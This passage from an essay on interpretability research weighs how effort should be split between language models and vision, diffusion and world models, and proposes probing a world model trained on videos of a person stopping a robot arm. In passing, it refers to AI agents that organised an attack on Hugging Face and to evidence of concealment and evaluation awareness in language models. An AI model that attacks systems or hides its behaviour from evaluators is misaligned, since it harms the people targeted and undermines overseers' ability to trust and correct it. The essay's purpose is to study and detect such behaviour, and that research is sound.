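How much effort should go to other models depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Amodei hopes that researchers can succeed at interpretability before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". If there is little time, existing models should get most of the attention. At the end of 2024, Wentworth thought that if reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 could lead to systems that improve themselves without help, this would happen within two or three years. Otherwise, he thought AI would need another invention as important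 as the transformer, which might take about ten years. Skill in examining unfamiliar networks would be worth much more on the slower path, because the dangerous systems might have a design that nobody has studied.

Wentworth's median guess was the slower path, with enthusiasm for AI collapsing within about a year. That collapse didn't happen, which is some evidence for the faster path and for a smaller *w* in the near term. He also worried that findings about current networks would lose their relevance even without a new kind of network. His example was a large reasoning model that in effect simulates a society talking to itself. The agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face were something like this, and researchers who had studied only one model answering one prompt would have missed much of what mattered.

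### The pull of what is easy to study

If researchers choose models because they are easy to study, they can miss faults in the models they leave out. Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. In text, a researcher can simply replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", but images have no equally simple swap, and adding random noise damages everything at once. William Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the neglect of multimodal models to this lack of good ways to alter images, and presents a method intended to provide one. He also reports that image encoders in multimodal language models represent differently shaped objects in much the same way, and that the models almost always fail to count the sides of abstract shapes. Researchers working only with text would not have found this fault.

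Researchers' earlier neglect of vision was not due to the tools failing there, either. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* describes sparse autoencoders as understudied in vision, but finds that their features have recognisable meanings and help models cope with unfamiliar kinds of data. *Prisma* presents a toolkit that makes such research easier by supporting more than 75 vision and video models and providing over 80 sets of trained autoencoder weights.

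Ease of study also affects which other models researchers choose. Joseph started with vision transformers because they resemble language models closely enough for many techniques to carry over. She expected diffusion models to need a larger conceptual leap, and she advised newcomers to learn language-model interpretability first. This was sensible advice for building a research community quickly. But if everyone follows it, the effort outside language models will go to the networks most like them, and researchers will overestimate *t* for less similar planners and action experts.

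The same habit distorts estimates of *w*. Most of the evidence of concealment and evaluation awareness comes from language models, partly because that is where people have looked. The lack of such evidence from world models reflects both their limited abilities and how few researchers examine them. Risk estimates based on published findings will therefore tend to favour the models that already get the most attention.

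Exploratory work can correct both estimates if it targets the networks that differ most from language models. For example, researchers could train a world model on videos in which a person sometimes stops a robot arm. They could then use a probe to test whether the predictor represents the person's next move, and patching to test whether that representation affects the planner's choice. If the tools failed even though the arm was clearly avoiding the person, that would be evidence that *t* is low for this kind of system. If the arm never took the person into account, *w* might be small for now. Researchers would need to publish either result so that others could correct their estimates too.
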